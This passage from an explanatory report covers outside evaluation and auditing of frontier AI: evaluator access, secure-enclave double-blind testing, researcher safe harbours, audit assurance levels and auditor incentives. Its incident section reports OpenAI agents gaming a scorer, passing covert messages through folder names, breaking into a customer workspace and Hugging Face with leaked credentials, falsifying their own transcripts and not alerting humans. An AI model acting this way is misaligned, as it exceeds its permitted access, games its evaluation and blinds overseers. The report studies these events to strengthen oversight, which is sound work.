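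Assessors also need the developer's records to interpret test results. A model may fail a task because its standing instructions forbid the task, or because the developer supplied worse software tools than customers will have. The developer may also have published only the results it got with safeguards on. In one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is better than nothing, but full test reports would have let METR judge for itself. To learn how a fault arose, assessors also need the records of the training run.

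Even complete access to one model does not show assessors who relies on it. Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, and the levels include neither customer lists nor usage logs. For studying shared errors, access to many models matters more than deep access to one. Kim and colleagues were able to compare different companies' models without internal access to any of them.

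### What the EU's Code promises assessors

The Code of Practice, published by the European Commission, requires developers to give outside evaluators appropriate access, information and time. It provides for access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards and treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. Developers must not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's responses without the evaluators' express permission.

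The Code leaves "appropriate" access largely undefined. It may mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues believe these phrases correspond to their three levels of access in ascending order, though the Code makes no such connection. If they are right, black-box access will often be too little, because under the Code's recitals appropriate measures often require "at least the state of the art". A developer could reply that the state of the art means whatever leading companies currently do, which is mostly black-box testing.

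The time limit is easier to check. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can use existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. AISI's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 suggest that short deadlines remain common. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may change the model while evaluators are still testing an old version.

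The rule against storing test questions is harder to check, because an evaluator can't confirm from the outside that a company has deleted the questions. Anthropic has reported that its outside evaluators use an interface that retains no data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

The same rule makes it harder to detect a dishonest evaluator. An evaluator with access to a model that refuses nothing could use it to plan a real cyberattack, and a developer that keeps no record of the conversation may never know. To address this, evaluators could keep sealed logs that an agreed third party could open if there were evidence of misuse.

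### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that a workable system has to protect both the developer's model and the assessor's questions. If an assessor uses the developer's ordinary interface, the developer can read the questions. If the developer sends the weights to the assessor instead, a leak could expose the developer's most valuable property.

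Contracts that forbid misuse don't prevent accidents. For example, a test question may end up in a log that later becomes training data. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models, though that research covered published tests. They know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that the evaluator could keep a test secret.

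One way around this problem is a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages. Each time the enclave starts, the chip makes a separate temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys that key when the enclave stops.

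The chip also computes a *hash* of the software in the enclave, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the hash with the private key to produce an *attestation*. Before outsiders send in any data, they can compare the signed hash with the hash of the program they expect. To deceive them, the computer's owner would normally need the manufacturer's help or a flaw in the chip or the software.

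Two parties who share one enclave need more than encryption to protect their secrets. For example, two millionaires may want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They can agree on a program that reads both balances, prints the name of the richer one and deletes everything. Both can read the whole program, so each knows it will not reveal the balances.

Secrets are harder to protect in an AI evaluation because the code itself contains them. The developer's code may reveal how it runs its model cheaply, and the assessor's code may reveal how the test works. Both want to keep their code private, but neither should trust code it can't inspect, because that code could copy its secrets and send them elsewhere.

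Trask and colleagues' solution relies on secret programs being made up of ordinary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers. The developer may black out part of its code if a checking program confirms that the hidden part uses only operations from an approved list. Since none of those operations can send data out of the enclave, the assessor can approve the code without learning how it works.

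### The Gemini pilot, step by step

AVERI's pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026, used this method. The unused questions came from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

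Trask and colleagues describe a procedure of seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model, while the assessor gathers its questions and test code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed fingerprint and check it against the software they expect.
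4. If the two sets of code must fit together closely, each side can share a dummy model or dummy questions for practice.
5. Both upload their secrets and their code, with parts blacked out if necessary.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, along with the proof that the hidden parts use only approved operations. Nothing runs until both sides agree.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side, or sides, they chose in advance.

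PySyft, the software that managed these steps, comes from the non-profit OpenMined. OpenMined's own account, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, states that Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the model's responses, and that the two assessors could not see the weights. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and AISI tested the software on the old model GPT-2 and five rows of biology data, all of it public, so no secrets were at risk.

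Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers in its evaluation. It then gave Google a confidential report, mostly qualitative with some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research. Google learned something about how its model performed without receiving the questions.

Trask and colleagues estimate that the extra computing time is less than 5%, or less than half an hour for a ten-hour test. They took this figure from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements of its own chips and did not measure it in the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing time. This legal and review work should decrease as organisations reuse the same contracts and software, but each new model may need another review.

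### What AVERI could not verify

The pilot did not fully implement the design. Google's engineers could not easily rebuild the code that runs Gemini from public components, so some proprietary code remained that AVERI could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI went ahead, but it had to trust that this code would not send out the questions.

Google's cloud business also ran the computer, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI was relying on the company whose model it was testing to confirm that the enclave was genuine. Google publishes the expected fingerprints of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the process that produces it. But they can't rebuild individual versions exactly, because each build uses Google's private signing keys. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also secret,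 so users have to trust the manufacturer about them.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim. The pilot made an accidental leak into training data very unlikely, which is a real improvement on a promise to delete the logs, but it gave less protection against a deliberate attempt by Google to read the questions. There is no sign that Google made such an attempt, but an assessor of a less cooperative developer would want an independent company to run the computer and verify the attestation.

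An enclave can't by itself show that the public uses the same model that the assessor tested. The developer could load a more cautious version for the test. To rule this out, assessors would need matching fingerprints from the computers that serve customers, and would have to repeat the check after each update.

Keeping results confidential also allows selective reporting. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. MINT Research identifies the developer as Meta. If 27 equally good versions took a test whose random error had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Requiring developers to register every test in advance and publish all the results would correct this, but keeping the questions secret would not.

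The pilot also gave AVERI only black-box access to the model, with no view of its internals, though it protected the questions much better. In principle, an assessor could send a program into the enclave to examine the activations and return only a short result. Charnock and colleagues think enclaves could make deeper access safer in this way, but the pilot did not try it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also ran on a single chip. The largest models need many, and the collaborators have not yet shown that the method works across a whole cluster.

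Recent events are a reason for caution about enclaves. Security researchers planted fake secrets in requests to commercial AI services and waited to see whether anyone used them. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many such services, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently a company that runs models only in enclaves. This single case doesn't show that the chips failed, since a fault in the surrounding software could cause the same leak. Assessors should therefore check the whole path their questions take, including any computer that handles them before encryption.

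Other methods may eventually reduce the need for trust. A *zero-knowledge proof* would let a developer prove a statement about its model, such as that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed such proofs, enclaves and other techniques. Charnock and colleagues warn that these tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can use them reliably on large computations.

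### Researchers without a contract

AVERI had Google's cooperation, but many useful discoveries come from people who have no agreement with the developer. A university researcher may test a model's safeguards by opening an ordinary account and asking for instructions that the terms of service forbid, but these requests look just like a criminal's.

The developer may suspend a researcher's account, which can end a study halfway through. It could also sue for breach of contract, and in some countries a researcher who gets round a technical protection may risk breaking computer-misuse or copyright law. Even a small chance of a lawsuit can deter someone whose university won't pay for a lawyer. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues' *Safeguarding third party AI research* examines major AI companies' policies and how the companies enforce them, describes barriers to independent evaluation, and proposes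 policies that would let more people take part.

The best-known proposal is a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. A legal safe harbour protects them from lawsuits, and a technical one protects their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, since a promise not to sue is of little use to someone who has lost access to the model.

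The main objection to protecting researchers is that criminals could pretend to be them. Advance registration would make this harder, but if the developer decides who may register, it can exclude its critics. A university or independent body could vet applicants instead. Protection could also depend on conduct, so that a tester who reports a flaw privately and harms nobody is covered even without registering. That would be fairer to unknown researchers, but they would learn whether they qualified only after taking the risk.

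The EU's Code gives independent external evaluators a limited safe harbour. Developers that sign it promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The promise covers only evaluators who do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats, and who follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of a finding, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

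Delaying publication for thirty business days, or about six weeks, is reasonable for a universal jailbreak, because criminals could otherwise use the method before the developer had fixed the model. The delay is harder to justify for evidence that a model marks down older job applicants, since publication would help employers protect people without helping attackers. A shorter limit would be better for findings that can't help an attacker. Someone independent also needs to decide when the exception for systemic risk applies, or a developer could use it to suppress the most serious findings.

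The promise appears in the Code's rules on access after release, under which developers select evaluators by criteria they publish, so it is doubtful whether it protects a researcher who simply opens an account. It also binds only companies that have signed the Code. People whom no developer has chosen therefore still have the least legal protection, although their independence is the hardest to question.

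### How much access is worth the risk

Developers' strongest objection to deeper access is that it could help someone copy or attack their models. Even apparently harmless numbers can reveal secrets. In the last step of a typical language model, the model multiplies a list of *d* activations, *h*, by a fixed table of weights, *W*, to get the scores for all possible next words:

*s* = *Wh*.

If the model has 100,000 possible words but *d* is 8,000, at most 8,000 of its score lists can be independent of one another. An assessor who collects 10,000 complete lists can find *d*, a clue to the model's size, by counting the independent ones. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can recover such details from the probabilities a model returns.

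A model's weights are much harder to steal if they never leave the developer's computers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it would take more than three years through a connection limited to 10 kilobytes a second, which is still hundreds of times faster than anyone reads. Apollo Research has proposed such limits for assessors who examine training runs, though the limits can't protect ideas short enough to remember.

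Assessors can also create dangerous material. A team that finds a reliable way past a model's safeguards has produced a method that an attacker could use, and its own computers may be less secure than the developer's. For the most sensitive work, it is often safest for assessors to work at the developer's offices and on its machines, with temporary accounts and a record of every file they open. Other industries routinely use such precautions. But they take staff time, and an assessor whom the developer can observe may find it harder to keep the test secret.

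*Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, matches types of access to the risks they create and the measures that could reduce them. It draws on workshops with 39 experts, some from frontier developers. This is more useful than debating whether access in general is dangerous, because running an unsafeguarded model through a monitored connection carries very different risks from taking away a copy of the weights.

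External assessments take staff time, but should take less with practice. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends combining technical protections with confidentiality agreements and developing shared guidelines. If every evaluation used roughly the same contract and security rules, lawyers would have less to negotiate. A single contact person at the developer could also spare its engineers from answering the same questions repeatedly.

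Delay does more harm, because a developer that waits four weeks for an evaluation may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, and the public may have to wait for a useful product. If all leading developers had to allow the same time for evaluation, none would lose much by being careful.

Assessors counter that shallow tests miss dangers. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, contends that Apollo Research, METR and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lack the time and access they need. Developers also benefit from credible tests. Citing the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, Charnock and colleagues observe that companies increasingly use outside results to show that their models are safe enough to release.

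Charnock and colleagues go further and suggest that, because companies often invite outside assessment without any legal duty, its benefits may outweigh its drawbacks. This inference is weak because companies have volunteered mainly for limited access on terms they helped to set, which is little evidence that white-box access would benefit them overall. It may still benefit the public overall, since the developer bears most of the harm from a leak and other people bear most of the harm from a missed danger.

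For every major release, developers should start with the easiest improvements, which are to give assessors a version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought and 20 business days. These would let assessors answer many questions that they can't answer with the public product, while revealing relatively little about how the developer built the model. White-box access makes most sense for large jumps in capability, or when there is evidence that a model recognises when it is being tested. Assessors can usually have this access on the developer's premises without taking anything away. By September 2026, key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The value of those commitments will depend on whether assessors may choose what to examine, because a developer can give access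 to many things and still withhold the most important one.

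## Auditing the company and investigating incidents

Suppose an assessor with full access to a model tests it for a month and correctly finds that its safeguards hold. A week later, an employee copies the weights onto a portable drive and sells them. The buyer can train the safeguards away, so the finding can't be relied on for the stolen copy. To identify this risk, the assessor would have had to examine the company as well as the model, including who could access the weights and whether anyone would notice someone taking a copy.

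### Risks that a model test leaves out

A developer can protect its public service well with passwords, usage limits and monitoring, but poorly guard the computers that store its model weights and research records. Thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, who suspect that many other thefts never became public.

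Developers also use models internally before releasing them, and some models are never released. Internal tools may have wider permissions than the public product. An agent that writes code for the company's training systems could do serious damage before any customer uses it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluator METR tried out a way to assess the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehavior across the major AI companies.

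The way a company makes decisions also matters, and model tests don't measure it. For example, two developers may get the same worrying test result a week before a launch, and one may delay the launch while the other pressures its safety team to narrow the test and sign off.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one of its parts. An auditor may examine the flagship product and miss a version with weaker safeguards that the company built for one customer. Or the auditor may test a model correctly, but the company then connects it to a new tool the following week. They therefore want auditors to look at the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company governs itself, all together.

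### How an audit proceeds

Suppose a developer's safety framework contains a rule that nobody may use a new model inside the company until it has passed certain safety tests and a named executive has approved it. An auditor wants to know whether the company follows the rule.

The auditor and the company first agree on a scope, such as all internal models between January and June. The report should list anything the scope leaves out and explain why. The auditor needs to be able to widen the scope later, because the most important problem may be discovered only after the work has started.

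The auditor next needs criteria that define what counts as following the rule. For example, they should specify whether a trial by three engineers counts as "use" and whether an approval signed a day late counts as approval. The auditor should settle such questions before seeing the evidence, so that neither side can adjust the answers to fit the results. Criteria can come from the company's own promises, the law and good industry practice.

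The auditor gathers several kinds of evidence, and each can expose faults in the others. For example, an approval form may be dated 3 March, while the computer logs show that staff began using the model on 27 February. Engineers may reveal in interviews that they know a way around the approval system. The auditor can also rerun some of the safety tests to check whether the company carried them out as described and whether it reported only the good results.

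Most auditors can't check everything, so they take samples. If staff used 200 models in the period and broke the rule with ten of them, an auditor who checks 20 at random has a 34% chance of missing all ten. Checking 60 cuts that chance to less than 3%.

A random sample can't reveal a model that is missing from the company's list. The auditor can look for missing models by comparing the computing power the company had with the amount its records account for. If 7% of the total is unaccounted for, and the company's largest known training run used 5%, the gap is big enough to contain an undisclosed run of that size. Such accounting is technically difficult, and auditors who spend only a few weeks at a company will probably have to trust its figures.

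If the company withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor should assume that the evidence is unfavourable, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The company should be able to correct factual errors in the draft report, but not to negotiate the conclusion, and the final record should include its objections. In the scheme Brundage and colleagues propose, the board and senior executives receive the full report, and the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

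An auditor might conclude, "The company followed its approval rule for 57 of the 60 models we checked. We could not examine models run by contractors." The auditor should also state what would make this conclusion lapse, such as the company rewriting the rule or engineers starting to use a system that doesn't keep the same logs. For a finding about one product, these conditions would include changes to the model version, the safeguards in force or the way customers access the product.

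The parts of a company change at different speeds, so they need to be audited on different schedules. An auditor could review management and security once or twice a year, examine training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to watch for daily changes in a public service. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be before an audit's conclusion no longer holds. If every small update invalidated the audit, the company would never have a valid one, but a series of small updates can add up to a different product.

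### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Two auditors could both report that they found no serious problems, for example, even though one spent three weeks with a chatbot and the other spent two years inside the company. The assurance levels would make that difference clear. They are separate from the access levels of Charnock and colleagues, which describe how much of a model an assessor can see.

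| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Questions and answers with several versions of a model, safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says about itself | There are no glaring problems in one system |
| 2: moderate | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of logs; safety documents; staff interviews | Months at least | That the samples are typical and the company is not setting out to deceive | The company did what it said it did in the areas examined |
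| 3: high | The full internal workings of all models; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Major concealment, such as a large secret training run, is very unlikely |
| 4: very high | Tamper-evident records; checks on the chips themselves; surprise inspections by several separate teams | Continuous | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | The company is complying even if it has tried hard to cheat |

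The most important step is from level 2 to level 3. At the lower two levels, an auditor can catch mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss deliberate fraud. At the higher two, the auditor looks for deception.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the baseline for every frontier developer, defined as a company whose general models are no more than a year behind the best. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the front. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. The largest developers can easily afford this but would have more trouble finding skilled auditors.

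They admit that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. In January they thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. The main obstacle is proving that nothing is missing. An auditor can verify every document the company provides and still not know about one it left out, and an employee can switch off a safeguard in seconds.

The public may mistake an assurance level for a safety grade. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible, so readers could not tell from a headline that a developer had "reached level 2" whether its models were safe.

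The scheme also covers only some systemic risks. It deals with misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It was not designed for wider changes such as the gradual loss of human skills or society's growing reliance on AI. Brundage and colleagues compared their categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, and found that the incidents outside them either did not involve frontier AI or did little harm. This is weak evidence that the categories are complete, because the database tends to miss slow or hidden harm.

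Recent reviews of Anthropic show how much access can vary at a single company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had far more access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

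The deeper assessment gave METR a better basis for its conclusions but left readers less able to check them. The more access an auditor has, the more the public has to rely on the auditor's judgement and honesty.

### Passing an audit by promising little

An auditor who holds companies only to their own safety frameworks gives them a reason to write vague commitments. Suppose Company A promises "appropriate monitoring" of its internal agents, and an engineer glances at the alerts every Friday. Company B promises to review every serious alert within an hour, and does so in 95 cases out of 100. The auditor would have to pass A and find fault with B, even though B monitors its agents more closely.

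Regulation does little to prevent this. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing rules contain few substantive standards, and that they generally require a company to have safety policies without demanding much of what is in them. They also graded company policies and laws by how fully each covers their four kinds of risk:

| Kind of risk | Company policies | California and New York laws | EU Code of Practice |
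|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended behaviour | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Social effects, such as emotional dependence | Partly | Not at all | Partly |

The policies of developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic fully cover only one of the four. An auditor who used only these policies as criteria would therefore start with gaps in the other three. Even these grades may be too generous, since they record whether a policy covers a risk, not how strict it is. For example, the sentence "We take appropriate steps to protect our weights" would count as covering information security.

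When a company sets a precise threshold, outsiders can dispute whether its models have crossed it. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for models that could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR could hardly have raised this point if Anthropic had promised only to "watch for signs of acceleration". Companies that set precise thresholds will face more public criticism of this kind than companies that don't, which is a reason not to treat every such finding as a disgrace.

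The remedy is for auditors to give two verdicts, one on whether the company kept its promises and another on whether the promises were good enough. Company A would pass on the first and fail on the second. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply law and industry practice as well as the company's own policies, but concede that nobody has yet written generally accepted criteria in enough detail. Until somebody does, the second verdict will be partly the auditor's opinion, but it is still worth publishing because without it company A can advertise a clean audit.

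### The attack on Hugging Face

After an incident, investigators can work backwards from a known failure. The most thorough public investigation of this kind in AI concerns the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. Much of what outsiders know about the attack comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a "flag", secret text that proves it got in. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly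 all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents could install software from a shared store on OpenAI's network. They could see one another's activity in the store, and they discovered that they could leave messages there by creating folders with the messages as their names.

OpenAI had an earlier warning. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to the store, and on 4 July heavy traffic from agents caused an outage. OpenAI paused some of its tests, dealt with the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and replaced the store with a fresh copy. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were leaving each other messages again.

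| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | An agent with an impossible exercise asks others for help, which starts the main message board |
| 9 July | Agents take over a workspace that another company's customer had rented online, and gain freer use of the internet |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet |
| 11 July | Agents upload a malicious dataset that lets them read files on a Hugging Face server, and later run their own programs there |
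| 12 July | Most of the agents stop at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any exercise. They could simply have submitted it, because OpenAI's scoring program did not check how they had obtained it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly believed that the program would check for cheating. They spent the following days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked.

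OpenAI did not know during the attack that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

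The investigators' main evidence was a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts, which record what each agent reasoned and did. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To estimate how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. It could trace only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that METR had about 30% of the relevant activity.

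OpenAI then invited the team back and gave it a much fuller set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR sampled another 100 messages and traced 99 of them to a likely author. Given the one miss, nearly 5% of the messages could still have come from agents outside the set, and the check did not cover messages sent by other routes. But METR no longer had to rely only on OpenAI's assurance that the data were nearly complete. Any outside investigator who depends on a company's selection of evidence could use the same method.

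The team found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some deliberately risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the group. The team found at most six agents that had considered warning a human, and none of them did. Testing a single agent would not have revealed this cooperation.

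The team also found that agents had learned to falsify their own records, so that an agent appeared to run one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such fakes. The fakes METR found were all small experiments, but more convincing ones would have been harder to find.

METR's findings corrected parts of the early story. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal solutions, but METR concluded that they were mostly trying to understand the scorer. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, said an OpenAI agent had accessed its systems. METR's report specifies that the agents entered a Modal customer's workspace and did not breach Modal's own infrastructure.

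The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR had AI agents do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The agents made errors that the team sometimes took a long time to notice, and an early search for deception missed the falsified commands. METR saw no sign that the agents lied, but could not rule it out. A second reading by another developer's model would have been useful, but OpenAI would have had to give a competitor's model access to the transcripts.

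### What the agreement left out

The agreement's biggest omission was how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, whether this was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. The chosen dates left out the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

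METR could not question the main model either, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. That was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it ruled out some simple experiments, such as giving the model a solvable exercise to see whether it still joined an attack.

The investigation therefore provides strong evidence of what the agents did. The evidence of why they did it is weaker, because it comes from their written reasoning, which may be incomplete. The investigation provides almost no evidence on whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack. To judge whether the decision to restart on 7 July was reasonable or reckless, an investigator would need to know what OpenAI's staff had learned from the outage, who approved the restart, and what objections they heard. An audit of the company would examine these questions.

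OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. In it, OpenAI wrote that METR's work had informed its analysis and that it had engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR had not seen the report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope, but a reader could easily take OpenAI's wording to mean that METR had checked it.

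METR's staff were also under pressure because they knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. They acknowledged that this had affected some of their choices in drafting and in negotiating redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. Investigators who can work only by invitation have a reason to soften their criticism, even when they are unpaid.

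Preparing evidence for an outside assessor can help a company find incidents that its own review missed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how, after OpenAI's disclosure, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts from its own hacking tests and found three cases in which its model Claude had broken into real systems. In August, staff collecting transcripts to give to METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic might otherwise never have found it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

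### How air-accident investigators work

In July, METR proposed that AI companies log their incidents and investigate the worst in depth. The Decoder reports that independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them. Under that proposal, a company could still refuse to admit outside researchers or limit them to a narrow set of questions.

When an airliner has a serious accident, international rules require the country where it happened to open an investigation, whether or not the airline agrees. In the United States, the investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency separate from the aviation regulator. The board decides what to examine and can compel companies to produce documents and testimony. The airline and the aircraft's manufacturer usually take part because the investigators need their expertise, but they work under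 the board's direction. The investigation is meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame.

This independence matters most when the cause of an incident long predates it. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Investigators examined both the final minutes of the flights and how Boeing had designed the software and won approval for it. The American board urged the regulator to re-examine manufacturers' assumptions about how pilots respond to alarms. Brundage and colleagues treat the case as a warning about letting companies certify themselves. If Boeing had been able to limit the investigation as OpenAI limited METR's, investigators could have described both flights in detail without examining how the software was designed and approved.

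The comparison with aviation has limits. An airliner crash is obvious, but OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack while it was happening. Aircraft must carry recorders that are hard to alter, whereas OpenAI's new software store wiped the agents' earlier messages, and the agents tampered with their records. By the time OpenAI copied the main message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks they probably didn't change anything important, but can't be sure. A right to inspect AI companies would be much less useful without a duty to keep records that neither staff nor agents can change undetected.

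Air investigations are also slow. They often take a year or more, and an AI developer may have replaced its model several times by then. METR published its report about six weeks after the attack ended. Air investigators partly make up for the delay by releasing preliminary facts, normally within weeks, while they continue working on the causes. An AI investigator could do the same and leave the training records for the later work on causes.

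Developers would still object that a full report could expose their trade secrets. OpenAI let METR publicly quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although METR's private report to the company contained more than a hundred. Air accident investigators also protect sensitive material. American law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board to release cockpit sound recordings, but the board, not the airline, decides which parts of the transcript are relevant enough to publish.

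## Who chooses, pays and checks the assessor

METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave it access. Most outside assessors of frontier AI work on similar terms. The developer chooses the assessor, often pays it, negotiates the scope and controls what it sees. The developer can also end the arrangement or decline to renew it. The assessor's staff may later be offered better-paid jobs by the developer, which gives those who hope for an offer a reason not to annoy the company.

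Refusing the developer's money solves only part of this problem. METR took no fee and AISI runs on public money, but both still depend on developers for access to unreleased models and internal records.

### What strictness costs

Suppose a firm makes a profit of $100,000 on each audit and finds an embarrassing problem every time. The developer hires it again 90% of the time if it plays the problem down, but only 50% of the time if it reports the problem in full. With a renewal chance of *r*, the firm can expect 1/(1 − *r*) audits in total, which is ten if it plays problems down and two if it reports them in full. Full reporting therefore costs the firm $800,000 in expected profit.

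A regulator could recheck some audits and ban any firm it catches being lenient. If each lenient report has a chance *q* of being caught, the firm's expected profit is

V = $100,000 / (1 − *r*(1 − *q*)).

A strict firm has nothing to hide, so its *q* is 0. The table also shows what happens if an outside body chooses the assessor and renews 90% of contracts whatever the verdict.

| Who chooses the assessor | Share of audits rechecked | Profit if lenient | Profit if strict |
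|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Developer | 20% | $357,000 | $200,000 |
| Outside body | None | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Outside body | 20% | $357,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the developer chooses its auditor, lenient audit firms still earn more than strict ones even when the regulator rechecks a fifth of all audits. The regulator would have to recheck about 44% to remove that advantage. If an outside body chooses the auditor, leniency no longer brings in more money, but without rechecks a lazy firm earns as much as a careful one.

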